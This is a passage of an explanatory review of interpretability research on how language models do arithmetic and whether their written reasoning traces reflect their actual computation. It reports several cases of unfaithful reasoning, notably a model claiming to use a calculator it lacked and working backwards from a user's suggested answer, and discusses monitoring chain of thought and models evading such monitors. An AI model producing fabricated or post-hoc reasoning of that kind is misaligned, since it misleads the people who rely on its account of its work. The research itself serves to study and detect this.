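Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct result, because the three matrices then cancel. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so Clock is a special case. For five objects there are several families of matrices, and which of them a network used varied with its random start.

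Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that test simple facts about the result, such as whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. Suppose the first rearrangement moves that object from place 5 to place $m$, and the second moves the object in place $n$ to place 1. The object that started in place 5 ends up in place 1 only if $m=n$.

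A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

| Place ($m$ or $n$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first rearrangement ($m$) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of the second ($n$) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The contributions cancel if $m$ and $n$ are both 2, but add up to −2 if $m$ is 2 and $n$ is 3. There are 25 tests of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and together they identify the result. Stander and colleagues call the mechanism a *coset circuit* because the rearrangements that pass or fail such a test form sets called cosets.

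The mechanism leads to some unusual predictions. A ReLU neuron turns −2 into zero, so some failed tests look the same as passed ones, and the network needs extra neurons to compensate. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value should remove this ambiguity. Across 128 networks, this change kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the remaining error. Reversing the sign of both contributions had no effect, while reversing only one cut accuracy to zero.

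Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits their circuits. They prove that, for the kinds of coset they observed, counting the cosets that two results share gives scores that correlate with those from the matrix formula. They also looked for the matrix multiplication itself and found it only in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. *A Toy Model of Universality*, however, reports recovering the product matrices from the neurons almost exactly.

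The coset account has the better causal evidence, because it explains why the absolute value helped and the matrix account does not. Either way, the two groups disagreed about how to describe nearly identical networks. It is easy to mistake competing explanations like these for competing mechanisms, especially if each comes from a different model.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that coset circuits, extended to approximate cosets, will cover every group. If they are right, one description would fit both the rearrangement networks and the modular addition networks, but they have not tested the many groups in between. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists as an open problem which families of matrices a network will learn, and with what probability.

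### Two ways to track a sequence

Language models that track objects through a series of rearrangements provide stronger evidence for different algorithms. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes two mechanisms.

The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, then pairs of the results, until one remains. With eight rearrangements, this takes three rounds instead of seven sequential steps. The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the whole series amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. This is easy to compute in a few layers because it doesn't depend on the order of the rearrangements. For five objects, it reduces the possible results from 120 to 60. The model then finds the rest of the answer by a process like the associative algorithm.

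The algorithms have different intermediate results, so activation patching can distinguish them. If a model computes parity separately, the effect of patching should depend on whether the original and altered inputs have the same parity. On average across both kinds of altered input, patching should restore about half the model's accuracy in one region of the network and all of it in another. Clock and Pizza also imply different predictions, but researchers found that the hidden activity did not match the prediction for Clock.

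These mechanisms meet more of the standard for different strategies than Clock and Pizza do. But the two mechanisms still both combine neighbouring rearrangements in stages, so whether they count as one strategy or two again depends on the level of description.

### Arithmetic in general language models

Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and accounts of how they do it look quite different at first. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics" in 2025, made up of many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. Some are active when a number falls in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder after division or when the two inputs are equal. No single neuron computes the answer, but their combined effect usually favours it. Removing such neurons badly damages arithmetic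 but leaves many other abilities largely intact.

*Close enough?* (2026) summarises a more orderly mechanism found by Kantamneni and Tegmark. In their account, models represent numbers on a helix, or coil. A point's height on the coil can give the number's size, and its position around the coil can give a remainder, such as the last digit if each turn covers ten numbers. To add $a$ and $b$, a model manipulates their helices to build the helix for $a+b$.

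These accounts may describe the same machinery at different levels. A neuron that responds to a range could be responding to height along the helix, and one that responds to a remainder could be responding to position around it. If so, the bag of heuristics is one way to carry out addition on a helix. This is plausible, but showing it would require tracing individual heuristic neurons back to the helix in the same model.

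A general model can also solve a familiar task differently from a small network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, a network like Nanda and colleagues' could add directly on a circle of twelve. Llama adds 10 and 5 in base ten, then converts 15 to March. It reuses this addition mechanism for all three kinds of question.

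Llama therefore computes an intermediate result that the small networks skip, which is a difference in strategy by almost any standard. The difference makes sense because Llama had already learned ordinary addition and could reuse it, while the small networks were trained only on modular sums. The evidence covers only one large model, so other language models may work differently.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared number representations more widely and found periodic structure across language models. A simple linear classifier could use this structure to separate numbers in only some models, depending on the data, architecture, optimiser and *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokeniser's effect was particularly clear in models trained from scratch on addition. When long numbers were split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000,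 and the models learned circular representations. When each number was a single token, several strategies could work, and the optimiser affected which representation the models learned.

### From single answers to written steps

The models in these experiments mostly answer without writing a reasoning trace, so the results concern what happens within a forward pass. Models that match there may still differ in their written steps, and vice versa.

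The tasks also have unusually clear structure. Circles suit modular addition because the numbers wrap round, so the problem itself may be the main reason networks converge on them. A question about law or chemistry has no such obvious structure, and models could have much more freedom in how they answer it. But a general model may have fewer options if it reuses the same mechanisms across many tasks, as Llama does with addition. Small networks trained on one task cannot show which effect is stronger.

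## Does a single model write equally readable steps in different ways?

When two models reason differently, the cause could be their training data, their design or their size. Studying a single model rules out these causes. If the same weights produce similar-looking steps by different computations, readable reasoning doesn't depend on one mechanism.

### Three calculations by one model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used *attribution graphs*, which are partial maps of the computation behind a single token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) had introduced the method on an 18-layer model. It works as follows:

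1. Train a stand-in for the parts of the network that process each token separately. The stand-in for Haiku has 30 million features, each active on few inputs and often recognisable as a concept, such as Texas.
2. Run the model on one prompt, adding correction terms for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce. Copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Drop the weak contributions and group similar features by hand.
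4. Test the resulting map by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

For example, Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

They then used the method on three traces in which Haiku had to supply a number partway through:

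- *The square root of 0.64.* The graph led back to the square root of 64, so the model really did calculate.
- *The cosine of 23,423.* Haiku can't work this out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. It was apparently guessing.
- *The same cosine, with a hint.* The user mentioned having worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed a cosine of 0.8 to end at 4. It wrote 0.8, and the graph traced this number to 4 divided by 5.

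A reader who knew that Haiku had no calculator could catch the guess. But the value Haiku got by working backwards looks like an ordinary intermediate result.

Interventions supported this account. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the trace ended at the new number every time. In the square-root problem, the model always calculated 8 and gave the right answer whatever the user suggested, though its trace sometimes included second-guessing.

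These are different strategies even by a fairly strict standard, because the answer depends on the intermediate step in the square-root trace, and that dependence is reversed in the trace with the hint.

However, the evidence covers only a few prompts, which Lindsey and colleagues chose because the method had worked on them. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had a clear hypothesis about each case before they looked. The method's correction terms could hide some calculation in the case where the model seemed to guess, and because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to the user's hint. The three cases show that one model can produce readable steps in different ways, but not how often it does.

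Haiku also adds 36 and 59 through parallel paths, one estimating that the sum is near 92 and another working out that the last digit is 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. But Haiku gave its explanation after a one-word answer, so the explanation is not a reasoning trace. If Haiku had written out the carrying before answering, its answer might have depended on those digits.

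### Several routes to the same word

Even a single step can have more than one cause. The graph for Dallas also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, alongside the two-step route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this in almost every prompt they investigated.

In an earlier study, *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in written reasoning. They gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures, such as "Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus." The model had to write out a chain of such facts and decide whether a claim about Max was true. Because the words were invented, it couldn't answer from memory.

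The researchers divided each solution into ten small tasks in which the model chose the next fact, copied it or drew an inference. The same attention heads performed much of the computation for all three kinds of task, although the researchers had expected to find a separate circuit for each. Keeping about 400 of the model's 1,024 heads preserved over 90% of its accuracy.

At each step, several heads wrote the same next word into the residual stream. Some took it from the original question, others from the text the model had already generated, and a few from the worked examples in the prompt, where the word had played a different role. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the pathways implement different algorithms. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since two heads can copy a word from different places by the same procedure. They also did not switch the pathways off one at a time, because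 other heads tend to take over when one stops working, so it is hard to say how much each pathway mattered.

If routes like these usually operate at the same time, the written steps and a shortcut may both contribute to an answer, in proportions that vary from one problem to the next. A trace can then be partly genuine and partly for show.

### Does the answer form before or during the trace?

If a model already has its answer before it starts writing, the trace may be only an explanation. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained linear probes to read the value of each letter at every layer and token position. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could read B with 99.7% accuracy before the trace began. It could read A, which takes two additions, only while the model was writing the trace. The researchers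 concluded that models do one-step sums in advance and longer calculations during the trace.

Their later paper, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), reversed half of that conclusion. With the same model and kind of problem, the accuracy for B was only 50.5% before the trace and reached 100% during it. Eight other models showed a similar pattern.

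The most likely reason for the change is that the later paper used a stricter test, in which no sum from the probe's training data appeared in its test data. There are so few single-digit sums that a probe can learn to associate the hidden states for "2 + 3" with 5, even if the model has not yet added the numbers. The new figure is still far better than guessing among ten digits, so the model may have partly worked out B in advance.

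Interventions in both papers suggest that the written steps affected the final answer. In the earlier one, the researchers replaced the hidden states for "2 + 4" in the question with those for "2 + 3", but forced the model to keep a trace that used 2 + 4. The final answer followed the trace in all 2,000 cases. In the later one, replacing hidden states in the trace could change the final answer, while replacing those in the question at that stage could not. Kudo and colleagues have good evidence that the model calculates as it writes, at least on these problems.

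### Why readable information may not be used

The two sets of results for B show that a probe can easily mislead, because a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model has computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a *control task*, in which researchers give each type of input a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. For the sums, they might assign a random digit to each pair of numbers.

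The model can't have computed random labels, so the probe's score on the control task measures how well the probe can memorise. The probe's *selectivity* is its real score minus its control score. A probe that scores 99% on real sums and 95% on random labels has a selectivity of only four percentage points, so its 99% score is weak evidence that the model did the addition.

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the rest of the network computes $3h_1$. A probe can read $h_2$ perfectly, but changing $h_2$ has no effect on the output.

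### Easy questions and hard ones

Kudo and colleagues' problems were artificial and their models fairly small. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A *probe* combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
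- With *forced answering*, the researchers interrupted the model and made it choose an option immediately.
- A *text monitor*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the answer the model had reached, or reported that there wasn't one yet.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer early in the trace, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

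Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor improved over the trace. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as quickly as the hidden states did. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, where the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

On an easy question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, R1 noticed partway through that the question specified Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction then changed at about the same time.

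Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning *performative*. That may be too strong, since people who are fairly sure of an answer often check the alternatives, and the check is real even if it changes nothing. The study's data also link the text to the model's internal uncertainty. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, compared with 4.5% in other traces. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such moments are genuine, but confident traces still contained some. They also found no consistent order between these moments and changes in the probe's prediction.

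### A settled answer or the next word?

An answer probe may also succeed by detecting the model's next word rather than a decision. This can happen just before the model names the option that is also its final answer, because its hidden state must already contain the information needed to write that option.

Han, Kim and Jeon separated these two signals in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026). In traces from logic puzzles, they found the points where the model was about to name an option other than its final answer. They then trained one probe to predict the option about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

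In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, at 86.7% and 24.0%.

To also check whether their probe was sensitive enough to detect a final answer, the researchers added a signal for the answer to Qwen's hidden states at a tenth of full strength. The probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%, so it could detect that kind of signal, but the model might encode its answer in some other form.

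These results do not refute *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues gave factual multiple-choice questions to another model, Qwen3-8B, and used a probe that could draw on the whole trace so far, the pattern reversed. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the next-option probe beat its own by 23. Before the trace had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was already 40 points above the baseline. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, and an attempt to find out which of these mattered failed because some probes did not train properly.

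The early answers in *Reasoning Theater* are therefore probably more than the words the model is about to write. Forced answering makes this more convincing, because the model itself gives the answer when interrupted. However, that answer may be a first guess that later steps could overturn.

Han and colleagues also swapped hidden states within a trace. Just before the model named one option, they replaced its hidden state with one from just before it named another. This made the model name the second option next in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any swap. This exploratory test suggests that a model can discuss different options and still reach the same final answer.

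### Two similar self-checks

Researchers can also measure what a written step contributes by rerunning the model from just before it and just after it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a quantity from reinforcement learning called *advantage*, which is the change in expected reward from taking a particular action. Here, the action is writing a step, and the reward is 1 if the model reaches the same final answer as in the original trace and 0 otherwise:

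$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the question and all the steps so far, and $a$ is the next step. $V(s)$ is the chance that the model reaches the original answer if it continues freely from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance that it does so after writing $a$. Du and colleagues estimate each chance from 50 new continuations. If 26 of the 50 continuations from before the step reach the original answer, and 47 of the 50 from after it do, the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

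Their main example, a correctly solved geometry problem, contains two similar self-checks. In one, the model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." This check didn't change the model's chance of reaching the final answer. Later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This time it found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

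Du and colleagues call a step *consequential* if it very probably changes the chance by more than ten percentage points. These made up about 2% of steps in traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its extended reasoning mode switched off.

The researchers then tested whether other models could pick out these steps from the text. Without special training, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did better, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55–60% of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest were consequential, close to the practical maximum. In traces with a correct answer, the figure was only 8–16%, when about 72% was possible. Part of the difference may arise because models sometimes invent a wrong answer at the end, which makes the crucial step easy to find.

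This is good evidence that readers can't reliably tell what a step does from how it reads. It is weaker evidence that the model uses many mechanisms, because both self-checks could have used the same procedure even though only one found a mistake. The answer may also depend on a step with no advantage, because including a step doesn't change the expected result if the model would always write some version of it. To show that the mechanism varies, researchers need to find out where the answer comes from.

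### Correct working that the answer doesn't use

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, come closer to this by comparing many examples of one task in one format. They asked models to multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 34 × 27, the partial products are 238 and 680, which add up to 918.

To test whether a model was using the products it had written, the researchers changed one of them slightly and let the model continue. If 238 becomes 241 and the model then writes 921, it is adding the written numbers. If it still writes 918, the answer must have come from somewhere else. The researchers used this test to label examples, then trained a probe to predict the label for new problems. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

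| | Answer appears to use the written products | Answer appears not to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Written products add up to the answer | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| They do not add up to it | 7.9% | 10.2% |

In nearly a quarter of the problems, the model wrote working that made sense but apparently got the answer in some other way. The model, task and layout were the same throughout.

The exact share is uncertain, though. The researchers counted every case that failed the substitution test as direct recall, but a model could also fail because it detected the altered number or added it incorrectly. In addition, the probes for the study's three tasks were only 83% to 91% accurate on new examples.

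Hong and colleagues summarise the match between the text and the internal evidence in one score. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for cases where the model uses the strategy in question and one for cases where it doesn't. For the table above, these are

$$\frac{2(58.4)}{2(58.4)+7.9+23.6}\approx0.79\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2(10.2)}{2(10.2)+7.9+23.6}\approx0.39$$

which gives an average of 0.59. Across three models and three tasks, the score ranged from 0.448 to 0.759. The other two tasks were answering questions that require two linked facts, and reporting whether a misleading hint had affected an answer.

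Training improved the match between the models' traces and the internal evidence, but in two different ways. In multiplication, the models began to rely on their written working. Among problems where the match improved, changing a partial product altered the output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. In the other two tasks, comparable interventions had almost the same effect before and after training, so the models had mainly changed what they wrote. A better match doesn't by itself show whether the trace or the internal evidence has changed.

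### Could these be modes of one strategy?

Much of this variety could come from a single general strategy in which a model answers directly when that is easy and depends on the written steps when it isn't. Recall and step-by-step calculation would then be modes of that strategy, and which one a model used would depend on the problem's difficulty. The contrast between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater* fits this explanation well.

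*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) provides more direct support. Jia and Mu took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then got the answer wrong.

| Problems | Gemma's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
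| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Of these sets, only the mathematics problems had altered numbers or operations, so Jia and Mu tried other combinations of problem and error. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of error. Verbal errors in the grade-school problems led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time.

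But a question can be difficult for a particular model for several reasons. Within the general-knowledge questions, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for miscellaneous facts about the world. Questions about miscellaneous facts don't obviously require more steps, but the model may know less about them and have little reason to reject a confident false statement.

The mode can't depend only on difficulty, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently guessed the cosine of 23,423 when it had no hint and worked backwards when it had one, although the cosine was equally hard to compute both times. In a similar test by Du and colleagues, adding a suggested answer to questions about moral judgements cut the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. A general strategy would therefore have to depend on what the prompt contains as well as how hard the problem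 is.

If the model has one strategy with several modes, some internal signal should select between them, perhaps one that reflects the model's confidence in a direct answer. A probe trained to detect this signal on arithmetic should also predict whether the model will rely on its written steps on factual questions. Changing the signal should make the model start or stop using those steps on the same problem. Separate mechanisms would be more likely if each kind of task needed its own signal, or if the mode still varied when difficulty and prompt were held constant.

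Jia and Mu ran part of this test. Their probes could tell whether the model ignored, corrected or followed an error about 75% of the time. However, the distinction between ignoring and correcting depended heavily on the instructions they gave the AI judge that labelled the examples. They then tried to switch Gemma from one behaviour to another by steering, but a single direction had no effect across 11,556 attempts. A combination of eight directions changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error. These results are evidence against a simple switch, but the model could have a selector that adding vectors does not affect.

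Even if researchers found a selector, "use whatever gives an answer" would be too vague to count as a shared strategy. A more precise rule could specify when a model calculates, recalls, guesses or works backwards, and models might well share it. The procedures would still differ, because changing a written step affects the answer in some of them but not in others. Procedures that bypass the written steps should be much rarer on problems that a model cannot solve without writing out steps.

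## Does having to write the steps force a common strategy?

The best theoretical argument for a shared strategy is that a transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the model can solve a problem with a long chain of dependent steps only by writing some of them down. Every model that solves such a problem must therefore use its trace as working memory, whatever its weights. If this is right, traces from different models may look alike because they all serve this purpose.

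### A chain too long for one pass

Start with 7. Multiply it by the first number in a list, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. Then do the same to the result with the next number. For the list 3, 9, 4, 6, 8, 2, this gives

$$7\to22\to49\to47\to33\to15\to31$$

Suppose a network has three layers and each can do one of these updates. One forward pass can get from 7 to 47. The hidden state that holds 47 is at the top of the network, but the next pass starts at the bottom, where it can't use that state. If the network writes 47 as text, the next pass can read it at the first layer and get to 31.

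A network that works through the updates one at a time, with at most $L$ updates per pass, has to write at least

$$\left\lceil\frac{n}{L}\right\rceil-1$$

intermediate results to complete $n$ updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 60 updates, a network that manages three per pass must write 19 intermediate results, while one that manages 30 needs to write only one.

Korbak and colleagues use this argument to explain why traces are worth monitoring. They separate a model's *need* to write out its steps, which arises only on hard enough problems, from its *tendency* to do so, which can produce a trace on any problem. They also assume that people can understand the text by default, which does not follow from the limit on layers.

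Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a related distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025). A trace *computes* if the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, and *rationalises* if the model could have reached the answer without them and the text only justifies it. Many of the best-known examples of unfaithful traces involve questions that the model could answer without writing out steps.

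The same text can be either kind, depending on the model. The three-layer network needs to write 47 to get to 31, but a deeper network that can do six updates in one pass doesn't. The deeper network might still rely on 47 if it writes it, so a model's ability to answer without a trace doesn't show that it didn't use the trace it wrote.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists have made the argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that fixed-depth *threshold circuits* can solve. Each gate in these circuits checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the circuits can grow wider, but not deeper, as the input gets longer.

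In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add. Their results depend on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what fixed-depth threshold circuits can |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including the order of five objects after a series of rearrangements |
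| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results for longer traces assume a slightly modified transformer. The advantage of about $n$ steps over none also depends on the conjecture that fixed-depth threshold circuits of reasonable size can't track long series of rearrangements. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody had proved it as of August 2026.

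The theorems describe how a fixed network behaves as its input grows without bound. They don't give the input length at which an 80-layer model no longer has enough layers. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Some problems that look like long chains can be solved in far fewer sequential steps. The updates above are an example, because a network can combine two of them before it has a number to apply them to. Multiplying by 3 and adding 1, then multiplying by 9 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 27 and adding 10. If each layer can combine neighbouring pairs, three layers can handle eight updates instead of three. The associative algorithm for tracking rearrangements works the same way.

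So whether a model has to write out its steps depends on the shortest chain of dependent steps in any method it has learned. The number of steps in a textbook solution is a poor guide to this.

### Different written methods, same constraint

Combining updates also gives a second way to write out the solution. The table shows both methods for the first four updates, with every number reduced modulo 50.

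| Written step | Updating a running value | Combining the updates first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 3 + 1 gives 22 | The first two updates together: multiply by 27, add 10 |
| 2 | 22 × 9 + 1 gives 49 | The last two together: multiply by 24, add 7 |
| 3 | 49 × 4 + 1 gives 47 | All four together: multiply by 48, add 47 |
| 4 | 47 × 6 + 1 gives 33 | 7 × 48 + 47 gives 33 |

Both traces are legible, and a shallow enough network would need the text as memory for either, but their intermediate results differ. Changing the starting number from 7 to 8 changes every line of the first method but only the last line of the second. If the same strategy requires matching intermediate results, these are two strategies, and the limit on layers does not favour either.

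Most models would probably use the running value, as most people would. If models do, it is likely because they learned from similar worked solutions. The strategy would still be shared, but it would come from the training data and could change with it.

Each step only has to fit within a forward pass, so the constraint also doesn't determine how a model gets from one written number to the next. One network might calculate 22 × 9 + 1, and another might combine several rough estimates, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds.

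The words in a reasoning trace also don't have to mean to the model what they mean to a reader. If the trace serves as working memory, it has to carry information forward, and any consistent code can do that. Reinforcement learning sometimes garbles traces without making the answers worse, and the small models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still answered most familiar kinds of problem correctly.

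Some tokens can help a model without storing a result. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained transformers that could solve certain problems only if a row of dots came before the answer. Each dot gave the network another position at which to compute in parallel. The dots don't let the network compute more steps in series, because they carry no intermediate result back to the first layer. A model can therefore need a trace for reasons other than storing results.

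### When the memory is not made of words

A model can also pass information between forward passes as vectors. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer transformer that produces six hidden vectors before it answers, each of which feeds into the next pass. The model can therefore work through a chain of steps without writing any of them down.

They trained the network in two modes on chains like the one in the example above. In one mode it wrote out every intermediate result. In the other it produced only the vectors and an answer, and training pushed its hidden state just before the answer towards the one from the written mode. This method is called CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation).

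On chains of two updates, the model did compute the intermediate result. Liang and Pan applied the model's output step to earlier hidden states, a technique called the *logit lens*. Across the six vectors, the correct intermediate number, one of 50 possible numbers, had an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

Activation patching showed that the model used this information. The researchers altered the first multiplier, which spoils the intermediate result, and then pasted in hidden states from an unaltered run:

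- At the marker just before the vectors, pasting after the second layer restored every answer.
- At the first vector, it restored about 80% of answers, and at the second, about 70% when the pasting was in the earlier layers.
- At the vectors after those two, it restored none, although the intermediate result was readable there too.

The model handled the last multiplier separately, copying it directly to the position where it gave the answer and combining it there with the intermediate result from the vectors.

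With three updates, both intermediate results appeared in the vectors. With four or more, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results. The pattern held for chains of 31 updates and when they varied the number of vectors from one to 20. The model had learned from complete written solutions, but it no longer seemed to reproduce all of their steps internally.

Liang and Pan think the model could leave out early steps because those steps don't always affect the answer. Modulo 50, for example, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so it no longer matters which of the two the model had. With a prime modulus such as 41, multiplying two different numbers by the same number from 1 to 40 always gives different results, so the answer depends on all the earlier steps. Accuracy dropped sharply with prime moduli, and even the last intermediate result was no longer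 readable.

For a modulus $m$, two numbers can merge only if the multiplier $x$ shares a factor with $m$. If $d=\gcd(x,m)$, every possible result comes from exactly $d$ starting values. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50, but 20 of those merge numbers only in pairs, so quite a lot of early information can survive several updates.

The explanation is more convincing because it also held for a task without multiplication. Liang and Pan made up arbitrary rules for moving between a fixed set of states and controlled how many rules merged states. On long chains, the last intermediate result was readable only when some rules merged states.

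These experiments test the need for memory separately from the use of words. On short chains, vectors carried the same intermediate results the model would have written, so a shared step-by-step strategy could exist without legible text. On long chains, the model did not work through every intermediate result even though it had a place to store them. Training on written solutions also mattered a great deal. When the researchers removed both this training and the matching of hidden states, even the last intermediate result disappeared on chains of 31 updates.

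This was a very small model on artificial problems, and other designs that reason in vectors may behave differently.

### Can one model continue from another's trace?

If different models use text as memory in the same way, one model should be able to work from another's notes. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a trace from another model in place of its own, then let the model answer. A separate model first removed any statement of the final answer from the trace.

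The problems were 100 medical calculations based on patient notes and 100 puzzles in which a model had to infer an instruction from five examples. The main measure was *consistency*, which was how often two models gave the same answer on the calculations, and a score for how similar their answers were on the puzzles.

Sharing a trace raised consistency from 25% to 66% on the medical calculations. On the puzzles, consistency rose from 54% to 62% with traces that several models had written together, sentence by sentence. The models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so improved accuracy alone doesn't explain the increase.

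The accuracy figures for the medical calculations show how strongly a trace can influence its reader:

| Model that answers | No trace | Its own trace | Trace from Nemotron (1.5B) | Trace from GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (1.5B) | 10% | 14% | 14% | 26% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 24% | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 43% | 24% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 38% | 30% | 40% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 41% | 34% | 44% |

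A good trace brought OpenThinker up to the level of much larger models, and a poor one nearly halved GPT-OSS's accuracy. This is causal evidence that the models take information from the text and that one model can use text from another.

If one model can finish another's reasoning trace, that is weak evidence that the two share a strategy for solving the problems. Suppose a trace works out that a patient weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall, and ends just before dividing 70 by 1.75². Any competent model can finish the calculation and get about 22.9, even if it would have approached the problem differently by itself.

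The experiment also doesn't test the argument about long chains. The models averaged 29% on the medical calculations with no trace and 32% with their own traces. Either these problems rarely needed a trace, or the models did some of their working in the answer itself. Four of the five models are built on Alibaba's Qwen models, so agreement among them may partly reflect their common origin.

Pal and colleagues then trained two other models on medical calculations with reinforcement learning and gave their traces to the same five readers. Consistency among the readers rose from 11% to 39% for the first model's traces and from 25% to 46% for the second's. The readers' accuracy rose from 25% to 44% with the second model's traces but stayed at about 30% with the first's. Readers of a model's traces can therefore come to agree more often without becoming more accurate.

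Sullivan and Koller found that reinforcement learning made some models' traces harder for others to follow. This seems to conflict with Pal and colleagues' finding, but the difference may be that Pal and colleagues' readers saw the problem as well as the trace, while Sullivan and Koller's saw only the trace. The problem may supply much of what a terse or odd trace leaves out.

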